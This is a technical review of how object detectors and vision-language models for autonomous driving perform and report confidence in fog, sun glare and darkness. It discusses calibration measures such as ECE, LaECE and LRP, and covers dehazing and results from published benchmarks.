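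Lighting also affects visibility in fog, particularly at night. Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati (2026), in *On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*, photographed a black disc inside a white ring through a fog chamber and moved the lamp from in line with the camera to 85° to the side. Above an optical range of about 40 m (5% rule), the angle made almost no difference to contrast. Below it, contrast was better with the lamp at 30° to 65° than with the lamp near the camera's axis, close to where a car's own headlights are, because the fog there reflected a bright glow back into the lens.

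The camera in the chamber was only 1 m from the target, so the 40 m limit doesn't apply directly to the road. But at the same visibility range, the contrast in a camera's image can evidently differ depending on where the light comes from. A system that used visibility alone to decide when to abstain, as Fauzan and Surya propose, would have to allow for the direction of the light at night.

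## Object detectors trained in clear weather and tested in fog

Unlike the VLMs in the fog experiment, an object detector can fail to output a box for a car hidden by fog, and the average confidence then includes no score for that car.

### Five detectors that trained only on clear days

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video. They then tested them without adaptation on 490 foggy, 1,661 rainy, 496 snowy and 487 night images from ACDC, another driving dataset. Another 3,563 clear BDD100K images served as the baseline. All the images have labels for cars, buses, trucks and people. Three of the detectors are YOLO models (the small YOLOv8n and the medium-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m), and the other two are Faster R-CNN and DETR.

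The accuracy measure is mean average precision, or mAP50, which counts a box as right if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5. For each class, lowering the score threshold keeps more boxes, and each threshold gives a precision (the share of kept boxes that are right) and a recall (the share of real objects found, which is one minus the miss rate). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP50 is its mean over the classes.

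The table gives the percentage by which mAP50 fell from its clear-weather value. Mahin and colleagues record any improvement as zero.

| Detector | mAP50, clear | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.00% | 29.38% | 23.53% | 57.51% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.15% | 24.57% | 23.32% | 52.76% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.00% | 24.11% | 24.36% | 53.58% |
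| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.00% | 19.15% | 16.05% | 50.39% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 2.97% | 35.39% | 24.40% | 62.90% |

By this measure, fog barely reduced the detectors' accuracy, while night more than halved it for every detector. But the mean understates the effect of fog because it gives all four classes equal weight, and the foggy images contain only 23 buses against 2,134 cars. YOLOv8n's average precision on buses rose from 0.54 to 0.66, which offset a fall from 0.53 to 0.46 for people. Without the buses, its mean would have dropped by about 5%. Its miss rate rose from 50% to 58% for trucks and from 55% to about 60% for people, and stayed just under 30% for cars.

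The study gives no visibility range in metres, so the fog may also have been light. Because the clear and foggy images come from different datasets, the cameras and streets changed along with the weather. If the ACDC streets are easier for the detector, they could offset some of the harm from fog.

Another limitation of average precision for driving is that it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If fog halved every score, mAP50 would stay the same, but a system with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would discard nearly every box.

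### Calibration in the same test

Mahin and colleagues also computed the expected calibration error (ECE) for each detector and condition.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.0163 | 0.0125 | 0.0144 | 0.0154 | 0.0140 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.0204 | 0.0125 | 0.0164 | 0.0174 | 0.0142 |
| YOLO11m | 0.0214 | 0.0187 | 0.0162 | 0.0161 | 0.0144 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.2017 | 0.2442 | 0.2843 | 0.2367 | 0.2557 |
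| DETR | 0.4383 | 0.5314 | 0.5484 | 0.5392 | 0.5790 |

DETR was by far the worst calibrated, and its ECE rose from 0.4383 in clear weather to 0.5314 in fog and 0.5790 at night. It was almost certainly overconfident, although ECE alone doesn't show the direction of the error. An underconfident detector's confidence can fall below its precision by no more than the precision itself, and DETR's precision at night was at most 0.35 in any class. Underconfidence alone therefore can't explain an ECE of 0.5790, provided that the ECE and precision figures cover the same boxes.

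All three YOLO models had a lower ECE in every kind of bad weather than in clear weather, which Mahin and colleagues interpret as reliable confidence. But the same models lost more than half their mAP50 at night, so a low ECE may not be enough to show that their confidence is reliable.

The choice of boxes may be one reason for this. The ECE formula in the study counts all detections, and the study gives neither a score cut-off nor the number of bins. Detectors can produce many boxes with scores close to zero, nearly all of them wrong, and such boxes are almost perfectly calibrated. Suppose a detector outputs 10 boxes scored at 0.9, of which seven are right, and 90 wrong boxes scored at 0.01. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029. The ECE can therefore be below 0.03 even when confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 for the only boxes that a car would act on. Without the cut-off, readers cannot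 tell whether this happened with the YOLO models.

The ranking of the architectures is also uncertain. DETR reached an mAP50 of only 0.28 in clear weather, so the shared training settings may not have suited it. Training can change calibration a great deal. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) trained Deformable DETR, a later relative of DETR, on the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, with larger images and four times as many passes through the data as earlier work. Its calibration error fell from 13.8 to 2.9 percentage points, and its average precision rose from 26.8 to 36.1. On the same dataset, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.058 for another transformer detector, RT-DETR-L, and 0.085 for Faster R-CNN. The ECE values of 0.2 and more in the ACDC test are therefore not inevitable for either design.

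### How missed cars drop out of the ECE

Even with a sensible cut-off, ECE can stay the same while a detector misses many more objects. For example, a set of images might contain 100 cars, with the scores of all kept boxes falling into the same bin.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the images | 100 | 100 |
| Boxes kept | 90 | 30 |
| Mean score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right boxes | 81 | 27 |
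| Share of boxes that are right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0 |
| Cars missed | 19 | 73 |

The confidence score is calibrated in both clear weather and fog, with nine in ten boxes correct. But the detector misses almost four times as many cars in fog. Calibration doesn't account for these misses, and neither does AUROC for error detection, because both use only the boxes the detector outputs.

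Fog tends to produce this pattern because it hides distant objects first. As their confidence scores fall below the threshold, the system discards their boxes. The remaining boxes belong mostly to close, large objects, which are easy to recognise. Because ECE is then calculated without the hard cases, it can stay level or even improve while the detector gets worse.

At night, YOLOv8n's expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly, from 0.0163 to 0.0140, while its miss rate rose from 30% to 48% for cars, from 55% to 75% for people and from 51% to 91% for buses. The test included only 57 buses, of which the detector found five, compared with 829 people and 2,000 cars.

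### Judging a detector by the boxes it keeps

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed to test a detector on the boxes that survive its threshold, and to report calibration together with an error that includes misses. Their calibration measure, localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), also takes account of how well each box fits. For one class with N boxes, sorted into 25 bins by score,

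LaECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) × |confⱼ − precisionⱼ × IoUⱼ|

where nⱼ is the number of boxes in bin j, confⱼ their mean score and IoUⱼ the mean overlap of the right ones. The final figure is the mean over all classes. If 90% of the boxes are right and overlap the true boxes by 0.8 on average, the ideal score is 0.72.

Oksuz and colleagues tested how useless boxes affect LaECE. Detectors usually keep the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image. On COCO, a detector called ATSS output 86.4 boxes per image, although the average image held 7.3 objects. The researchers filled the remaining places with one-pixel boxes that had a score of zero and a random class. LaECE improved as they added more of these boxes, while average precision did not change.

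The localisation-recall-precision error (LRP) does penalise dummy boxes, and it counts missed objects too. In its simplest form, where any overlap can count as a match,

LRP = [FP + FN + Σ(1 − IoU)] / (FP + FN + TP)

FP is the number of wrong boxes, FN the number of missed objects and TP the number of right boxes, and the sum runs over the right boxes. If the right boxes in the example with 100 cars have a mean IoU of 0.8, LaECE is 0.18 in both clear weather and fog, so a better calibration measure alone doesn't reveal the misses. LRP rises from (9 + 19 + 16.2)/109 = 0.41 in clear weather to (3 + 73 + 5.4)/103 = 0.79 in fog.

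LRP error rises when a detector keeps too many boxes or too few, so it is lowest at some threshold in between. Oksuz and colleagues use validation images to choose that threshold for each class. On COCO the best value was around 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, and each detector then kept about six boxes per image. Using 0.5 for both would have favoured one of them for reasons unrelated to its quality.

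They also had the detector reject an entire image if its uncertainty was too high. They calculated uncertainty by averaging 1 minus the score for the three highest-scoring boxes. With this measure, two detectors trained on driving scenes separated other driving images from images without any of the trained object types with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. Uncertainty also rose with the severity of artificial distortions, including fog. This measure is more promising for fog than ECE because it rises when confident boxes disappear. It would probably also rise on an empty road, so a car would need other evidence about visibility to tell an empty road from one hidden by fog.

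### Recalibration on Foggy Cityscapes

Kuzucu and colleagues adopted the same approach and changed the calibration target. Under the usual rule, a box with an IoU of 0.48 is simply wrong and should have a score of zero, though it may still tell the car roughly where something is. Their version, LaECE₀, asks each score to match the IoU itself:

LaECE₀ = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) × |confⱼ − mean IoUⱼ|

The mean now covers all boxes in the bin, and a box that matches nothing has an IoU of zero.

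One study recalibrated Deformable DETR using 250 clear Cityscapes images that the detector had not trained on. For each class, it discarded the lowest-scoring boxes, used isotonic regression to predict IoU from the score, and set a new threshold for the corrected scores. Both cut-offs were chosen by LRP. The study kept the corrections and thresholds fixed when testing on other clear images, on Foggy Cityscapes and on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of artificial distortion. Foggy Cityscapes adds three levels of simulated fog to the original street scenes. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) explains that the fog depends on distance, which comes from depth maps. All values below are percentages, and lower is better.

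| Test images | LaECE₀ before | LaECE₀ after | LRP before | LRP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20.3 | 9.0 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
| Foggy | 18.5 | 10.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| Distorted | 21.4 | 16.4 | 80.2 | 80.5 |

Before recalibration, the detector had a slightly lower calibration error in fog than in clear weather, although its LRP was 12 points higher. The YOLO models showed the same pattern, but this comparison used the same streets with and without fog, and thresholds that suited the detector.

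Isotonic regression cut LaECE₀ in fog from 18.5 to 10.0, even though the fit used only clear images. Three methods that build calibration into training did much worse in fog, scoring between 20.0 and 24.7. By contrast, the temperature fitted on clear satellite images didn't help with cloudy ones. Isotonic regression probably worked in fog because much of the detector's error had little to do with weather. The detector wasn't trained to output the IoU as a score, and correcting that mismatch helps in both clear air and fog. The benefit shrank as the images differed more from the calibration set, from 11.3 points in clear weather to 8.5 in fog and 5.0 under the artificial distortions. When Kuzucu and colleagues repeated the experiment with everyday photographs and tested on a different dataset, LaECE₀ rose slightly, from 16.4 to 17.2.

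The fog was also moderate. Visibility was 600, 300 or 150 m under the 5% rule, and the published figures average all three levels. Even at 150 m, a car 60 m away keeps about 30% of its contrast, so the result doesn't show that a clear-weather correction would still work in fog dense enough to hide that car.

LRP stayed at 69.4 to 69.5 because recalibration only changes the confidence scores of existing boxes. It cannot recover a hidden car if the detector produced no candidate box for it. If there is a low-confidence box, a lower threshold could recover it but would also cause more false alarms. This is the idea behind setting thresholds by weather.

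Recalibration made individual scores only slightly more accurate. Kuzucu and colleagues also measured the average difference between each box's score and its own IoU, without sorting boxes into bins. In fog, this error fell only from 22.3 to 21.2 points. The errors of individual boxes largely cancel within a bin, so LaECE₀ can be low even when scores are typically off by about 0.2.

The paper reports results in a way that makes missed objects easy to see. It reports that Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors in the comparison, finds 77.3% of objects in everyday photographs. Of its boxes, 89.9% are right, the mean IoU is 81.2%, and the average score is off by 19.3 points. An engineer would learn much more from the same four figures for each level of fog than from an ECE.

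### Scores in a fog chamber

Results from simulated fog may not hold for a real camera. Two groups at CARISSMA, a test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, recorded confidence scores in a hall filled with artificial fog.

In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025) placed a pedestrian dummy 10 to 50 m from a camera and measured visibility as the fog cleared. They tested YOLO11x and DETR, both trained on COCO, and discarded boxes scored below 0.5.

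| Condition | Distance (m) | YOLO11x score | DETR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

In fog with 10 m of visibility, a dummy 10 m away should keep only a few per cent of its contrast. YOLO11x detected it with a confidence of 0.83, higher than for the same dummy at 50 m in dry air. At greater distances in low visibility, YOLO11x did not detect the dummy.

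A system that monitored only its detection scores would have little warning of that loss. The cut-off exaggerates the effect because the data exclude any scores below 0.5. Fadl and colleagues used confidence as their only metric and call for more metrics in a fuller evaluation. The test also used a single static dummy, so it can't show how often detections with such scores are correct.

An older experiment in the same hall used a much lower cut-off of 0.1. Rothmeier and Huber (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, filmed a dummy car moving away from the camera at 20 km/h, five times each in clear air and dense fog. They labelled 220 frames per run and tested eight versions of four detectors. In fog, SSD's scores began to fall around frame 60 (about 15 m at the stated speed and frame rate), and it stopped detecting the car after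 frame 120 (about 29 m). Scores for Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv3 began to fall around frame 100 (about 24 m). Rothmeier and Huber could see the car clearly until about frame 150.

Confidence can therefore fall before the detector loses an object, if the system keeps low-confidence boxes long enough to register the drop. The published curves probably make the decline look smoother than it was, because they average five runs. Rothmeier and Huber explain that YOLOv3's average never drops below 0.2 because it found the car throughout one run. This explanation only makes sense if a missed car counts as zero, so a falling average can mean lower scores, more runs without a box, or both.

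When SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN produced a box, its IoU stayed above 0.8. Only YOLOv3's boxes became gradually less accurate. Average precision fell from 0.999 to 0.807 for the best RetinaNet version and from 0.893 to 0.080 for the worst SSD version. These detectors are old, but the results show that a detector can miss most objects in fog while its remaining boxes still fit well.

### Removing the fog from the image

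Dehazing software tries to restore the contrast before the image reaches the detector. A classical method, the dark channel prior, starts from the observation that most small patches of a clear outdoor image, apart from the sky, contain a pixel that is nearly black in at least one colour. The brighter that darkest value is, the more fog the software assumes. From this it estimates the transmission t and the fog brightness A, and reverses the fog equation:

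J = (I − A) / max(t, t₀) + A

The lower limit t₀ prevents division by a transmission close to zero. The division restores contrast, but at a transmission of 0.1 it also multiplies camera noise and rounding errors by ten. Where the pixels retain no usable differences, it amplifies only noise.

Saptoto, Andono and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Weather-Adaptive Dehazing Effects on YOLOv9 Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, measured how such processing affects the scores. They used DAWN, a set of 1,015 traffic images taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. Unlike the detectors in the ACDC test, their YOLOv9 model had trained on bad weather. They applied the dark channel prior to the foggy images and local contrast enhancement to the others.

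After dehazing, the detector returned 69 fewer boxes in fog, with stable mean confidence, and 127 more in snow, where mean confidence fell by 7.9 points. The mean score doesn't show whether the processing helped in either case. The extra boxes in snow could have lowered the mean because their own scores were low, even if the scores of the original boxes didn't change. The missing boxes in fog could be false alarms or vehicles that the detector no longer found. Saptoto and colleagues advise against classical dehazing in fog because it introduces artefacts, but that advice is tentative because the test set had only 26 foggy images.

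Across all four kinds of weather, recall rose by 12.3% and precision by 7.1%, yet mAP50 fell by 14.7%. Saptoto and colleagues attribute the fall to less accurate boxes. But if precision and recall used the same IoU rule as mAP50, poorly fitting boxes would have lowered them as well. Dehazing may also have disturbed the ranking of the boxes by score, which affects average precision. Average precision for bicycles fell by 49.4 points, which alone would lower a mean over six classes by about 8 points.

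Training on foggy images seems to help more than restoring them. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) tested both methods with YOLO11 models, though for drones rather than cars. Restoring the images improved models trained only on clear ones, but their accuracy stayed below the clear-weather level. Adding foggy images to the training set gave a larger and more consistent improvement, and restoration then added little. *Quantifying the impact of fog on autonomous driving object detectors* (Kore, 2023) found that, on road images with synthetic fog, fine-tuning increased a detector's persistence in identifying vehicles by 4.69% in light fog and 23.65% in heavy fog.

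## Glare and underexposure from backlight

A low sun adds stray light inside the lens, whereas fog adds light between the scene and the camera. The sun's brightness also makes the camera reduce its exposure, which leaves much of the road too dark.

### What a low sun does to a camera

A pixel on the sensor collects light while the shutter is open, and its output rises with that light up to a maximum. Let L be the light from one point in the scene, S the stray light that falls on the same pixel, and e the exposure, which combines shutter time, aperture and amplification. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel's value is roughly

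I = min(1, e(L + S))

When e(L + S) reaches 1, the pixel saturates, and all brighter points get the same value. The sun and the sky around it usually saturate, and parts of the road can too. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) separates direct glare, where a low sun shines straight into the camera, from indirect glare, where an overexposed patch makes lane markings impossible to detect. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a dataset with examples of both, including wet roads where glare hides the markings.

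Stray light is sunlight scattered by the lens surfaces and by dust or scratches on the glass. It brightens the image, most strongly near the sun. Because it adds the same amount of light (S) to a dark pedestrian (L₁) and the brighter road behind (L₂), their relative contrast falls from |L₁ − L₂| / (L₁ + L₂) to |L₁ − L₂| / (L₁ + L₂ + 2S). Fog has a similar effect that grows with distance, but stray light depends only on direction, so a pedestrian 10 m away can lose as much contrast as one 60 m away in the same part of the image.

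Some sunlight also bounces between the lens elements and forms streaks, rings or coloured spots, known as flare. These can cover an object or look like a lamp.

Automatic exposure causes the dark side of backlight. To keep a bright sky within range, the camera lowers e for the whole image. Suppose that the sky has a brightness of 10,000 in arbitrary units, the road 300 and a pedestrian in dark clothes 100. On a linear scale of 256 levels, the image then contains these values:

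| Exposure and stray light | Pedestrian | Road | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set for the sky, no stray light | 3 | 8 | 255 |
| 20 times longer, no stray light | 51 | 153 | 255 (saturated) |
| Set for the sky, stray light of 800 | 23 | 28 | 255 (saturated) |
| 20 times longer, stray light of 800 | 255 (saturated) | 255 (saturated) | 255 (saturated) |

Ordinary image files give dark tones more levels than a linear scale does, which helps a little in the first row.

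### What exposure control and high dynamic range can recover

A longer exposure makes a backlit pedestrian visible but overexposes the sky, which is often acceptable on the road. This approach fails if a traffic light hangs in front of the sky, or if stray light is so strong that the pedestrian saturates as well. A high dynamic range (HDR) camera avoids this trade-off by combining a short exposure with a long one. It can recover both dark objects and bright areas, as long as at least one exposure recorded each of them properly. Objects that move between the exposures can leave double edges, and the sun itself may saturate even the shortest exposure.

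Neither method removes the veil, because stray light reaches the sensor together with the light from the scene. Software can estimate S and subtract it, but not the noise it adds. Because light arrives as separate photons, a pixel's count varies by about √n around an average of n. If the pedestrian contributes 100 photons and the road 300, the difference of 200 is ten times the noise of √400, or 20. With 800 stray photons on each pixel, the noise rises to √2,000 and the difference is only 4.5 times as large. With 20,000 stray photons on each, the difference is about equal to the noise.

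Processing can help when the image still contains the needed information. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that a method that treats saturated pixels separately improved object detection, tracking, depth estimation and lane detection. Such methods have to handle differences in how glare looks, which depends on the camera, the shutter speed and the exposure level (*Robust Glare Detection*, 2021).

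### Object detectors in real glare

Few tests use real sun glare, and they measure accuracy but not calibration. *GLARE* (2022) introduced a dataset of traffic-sign images taken in sun glare. It reported that common detectors trained on LISA, an existing traffic-sign dataset, performed drastically worse on glare images, and that training on such images improved performance significantly. Part of the problem is therefore unfamiliar input, which more data can fix.

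A detector trained on poorly exposed and blurred images can still miss many vehicles. In *Edge-Assisted Object Perception for Autonomous Vehicles under Challenging Exposure and Blur Conditions*, Wang, Yao and Shi cite crashes in sun glare as one reason to study these conditions. They drove a test car through residential areas, local streets and highways, and selected 800 daytime images with moderate to severe exposure problems or blur. They trained YOLOv8n on 640 of the images and tested it on the other 160. At a threshold of 0.5, 97.6% of its car boxes and 81.4% of its truck boxes were correct, but it missed 37.5% of the cars and 71.8% of the trucks.

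The detectors miss many vehicles, but a high share of the boxes they draw are correct, which is the same pattern that fog produces. It is unclear how much of the pattern here comes from the light, because the results combine exposure problems with blur and include no clear images for comparison.

### Five VLMs with artificial glare

In 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mercedes-Benz and the University of Massachusetts published a broader test of confidence, *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026). They asked five VLMs of about 4 to 10 billion parameters questions about driving scenes. Three are general models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B), and two are specialised for driving (DriveFusionQA-4B and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B).

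The questions came from four datasets:

- DrivingVQA consists of multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, of which the study used 1,000.
- NuScenes-QA-mini has 1,117 questions about objects around a car with several cameras, such as how many there are or what they are doing. GPT-4 judged whether the free-text answers were right.
- STRIDE-QA Bench asks for numbers. An answer counts as right if the distance is within 25% of the true value and the heading within 10°. The study used 1,000 questions.
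- Open Spatial Reasoning has only 50 questions, about positions in three dimensions.

For the glare condition, software added a round bright spot to each image at a random position:

I′ = clip(I + 255α exp(−d² / 2r²))

Here d is the distance from the centre of the spot in pixels, r is between 150 and 300, α is between 1.0 and 1.5, and the clip function limits the result to between 0 and 255. With middle values (r = 225, α = 1.25), even black pixels turn white within 150 pixels of the centre, and mid-grey pixels turn white within about 305.

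The fog condition mixed each image with a cloudy pattern, leaving 20% to 60% of the original contrast. As in ImageNet-C, the loss of contrast didn't depend on distance. Motion blur smeared each image horizontally over 15 to 34 pixels. For lens occlusion, the software replaced two to four elliptical areas with a heavily blurred copy, which looks more like grease or water than opaque mud.

The results for NuScenes-QA-mini are below, with accuracy first and ECE second, both in per cent.

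| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 / 49.5 | 29.5 / 63.4 | 40.6 / 52.2 | 41.5 / 51.9 | 40.9 / 51.2 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 / 54.7 | 29.8 / 63.3 | 35.2 / 58.0 | 34.6 / 59.5 | 36.3 / 57.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 / 29.5 | 37.2 / 40.4 | 42.3 / 32.3 | 39.8 / 33.4 | 44.7 / 29.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 / 19.1 | 45.1 / 21.9 | 47.4 / 19.8 | 44.2 / 20.6 | 43.6 / 20.4 |
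| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 / 23.8 | 36.4 / 22.0 | 37.7 / 21.6 | 36.3 / 23.1 | 37.2 / 23.3 |

Glare was the most harmful condition for the three general models, lowering Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 12.6 points. Fog lowered no model's accuracy by more than 2.8 points. This fits the earlier experiment with fog measured in metres, where models failed only after nearly all the contrast had gone.

### Working out the confidence from accuracy and ECE

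The paper doesn't list the models' mean confidence, but the table is enough to estimate it. If a model is overconfident in every bin, each term |accₖ − confₖ| in the ECE equals confₖ − accₖ, and the weighted sum is

ECE = mean confidence − accuracy

Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by almost a third, from 42.1% on clean images to 29.5% in glare. Its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 49.5 points on clean images and 63.4 points in glare, so mean confidence rose slightly, from 91.6% to 92.9%.

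If some bins are underconfident, accuracy plus ECE is only an upper limit on mean confidence, but the Brier scores suggest that the estimate is close. If every prediction had the estimated confidence, 0.916 on clean images and 0.929 in glare, the Brier scores would be 0.489 and 0.610, compared with the reported 0.475 and 0.600.

| Model | Accuracy + ECE, clean | Accuracy + ECE, glare | AUROC, clean | AUROC, glare |
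|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.6 | 92.9 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 92.7 | 93.1 | 63.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 74.0 | 77.6 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 69.1 | 67.0 | 51.7 | 55.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 59.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 54.9 |

All values are percentages, so an AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing. The AUROC comes from a separate uncertainty score called VAUQ, which combines the entropy of the model's prediction (how widely the probability is spread) with a measure of how much the important parts of the image contributed. Even with this image information, VAUQ separated right from wrong answers poorly in glare.

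DriveFusionQA's results in glare show why one measure isn't enough. Its accuracy rose by 1.1 points, or about 12 questions, and its ECE improved slightly, from 23.8 to 22.0. But its AUROC fell by 6.7 points, so the uncertainty score became less useful for finding wrong answers.

Alpamayo is a partial exception on STRIDE-QA Bench. Its accuracy was 9.5% on clean images and 8.6% in glare, while accuracy plus ECE fell from 66.1 to 60.6. The sum fell further, to about 57, in fog and with lens occlusion. Confidence therefore fell on degraded images, but it remained much too high for a model that is right less than 10% of the time.

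### How the artificial spot differs from a low sun

The bright spot in this test reproduces little besides saturation, which makes the test too easy in some respects. At three radii from its centre, the spot adds only about four brightness levels, whereas real veiling glare can spread over the whole frame. The software also doesn't change the exposure, but a real camera facing the sun would reduce it and darken the pedestrians and cars in the rest of the image. A real lens might also add streaks and ghost images.

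In other respects the test is too hard. The software drew a new spot for every image, so each camera around the car had its own sun, while a real low sun shines into one or two of them. This could be one reason glare did so much harm on NuScenes-QA-mini. A random position can also put the sun in the middle of the road. The formula sets the size of the spot in pixels, so the spot covers a larger share of a small image than of a large one, and the severity may differ between the four datasets.

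### Answers that don't depend on the image

On DrivingVQA, the artificial glare changed accuracy by at most one point for any model, and no other condition changed it by more than 2.2 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, glare lowered the ECE from 21.5 to 19.8. The models might have handled the damaged images well, or they might have made little use of any images. Their AUROC was between 49 and 57 on clean images, so the uncertainty score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even without glare.

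An earlier benchmark, DriveBench, included the control needed to distinguish the two explanations. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 VLMs on clean driving images, images with 15 kinds of corruption, and completely black images. One set of questions asked what an object was doing and gave three options, so guessing should give about 33% accuracy.

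| Model | Accuracy, clean image | Accuracy, black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% on the clean images. Four of the seven models did about as well with no image as with one. Xie and colleagues attribute this to general knowledge and to clues in the wording, since each question named the camera and the position of the object. For example, a car straight ahead in the front camera is usually going ahead, and LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer under every corruption. The results below 33% may come from models that declined to answer, because a refusal counts as wrong.

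A model that ignores the image will have the same accuracy in glare as on a clear day, and probably much the same confidence. Stable accuracy is therefore good evidence of robustness only if accuracy falls without the image. Mammen and colleagues didn't test this on DrivingVQA.

DriveBench also tested questions that mention the corruption. Mentioning the brightness corruption cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.7 points. Mentioning darkness cut it by 13.0 points and cut LLaVA-NeXT's by 20.6. Some answers changed from correct ones to statements that the image was too damaged to judge, which score zero but would be the better response in a car. This resembles the fog experiment, in which models abstained more readily when an answer option included the reason.

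However, a model can recognise image damage without being able to use that information. When asked directly, the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified the type of weather or lighting corruption in 69.7% of cases. But its accuracy on driving questions hardly changed when the question named the corruption.

### Directing the model to the relevant part of the image

If a VLM relies too little on the image, one remedy is to emphasise the regions that matter for the question. Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA) does this without retraining, using the model's own attention to find those regions. Mammen and colleagues applied it to all five models.

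Under glare, VEA raised accuracy in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, lowered it in eight and left two unchanged. Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.4 points on NuScenes-QA-mini, less than half of what it had lost to glare, and 8.6 points on STRIDE-QA Bench. LLaVA-OneVision lost 2.4 points on NuScenes-QA-mini. Gemma lost 14 points on Open Spatial Reasoning, but that is only seven answers out of 50.

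With VEA, Alpamayo's accuracy on DrivingVQA rose by 6.7 points in glare and by 7.4 on clean images, so the gain had little to do with glare. Its AUROC, ECE and Brier score on that dataset all got worse. VEA can emphasise a dim pedestrian, but saturated pixels contain no detail for it to emphasise.

The method also adds a step, which usually took less than a second but took about 1.3 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA on STRIDE-QA Bench. A car at 100 km/h travels 83 m in 3 seconds.

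### Confidence in underexposed images

Mammen and colleagues didn't test darkness. The closest evidence comes from Ferdous's two experiments on food photographs, both from July 2026. The first used Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM and included three levels each of glare and low light. For glare, the software multiplied the brightness of every pixel. At the highest level, a factor of 3, every value above 85 out of 255 became white. For low light, it multiplied brightness by a number below 1 and added random noise.

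| Condition | Qwen2-VL accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal | SmolVLM accuracy | SmolVLM mean internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.935 |
| Glare × 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.935 |
| Glare × 2.2 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.915 |
| Glare × 3.0 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.905 |
| Low light × 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.940 |
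| Low light × 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.926 |
| Low light × 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.838 |

For Qwen2-VL, internal confidence remained a good guide to errors in glare and in moderate darkness. In severe darkness, where the model made the most errors, it was no longer a good guide, and its AUROC dropped to 0.62 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.75). Accuracy fell by 0.77 in that condition, while internal confidence fell by only 0.06 and stated confidence by 0.03.

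The arithmetic of temperature scaling explains why a correction fitted on clean photographs made this worse. For a single confidence c, dividing the log-odds by T = 0.5 gives

c′ = c² / (c² + (1 − c)²)

The correction raises confidence on clean images from 0.90 to 0.988, close to the accuracy of 0.99. In severe darkness, it raises confidence from 0.87 to 0.978 while accuracy stays at 0.22. That gap of 0.758 is close to the reported ECE of 0.756. In severe glare, the correction roughly doubles the ECE, from 0.055 to 0.116.

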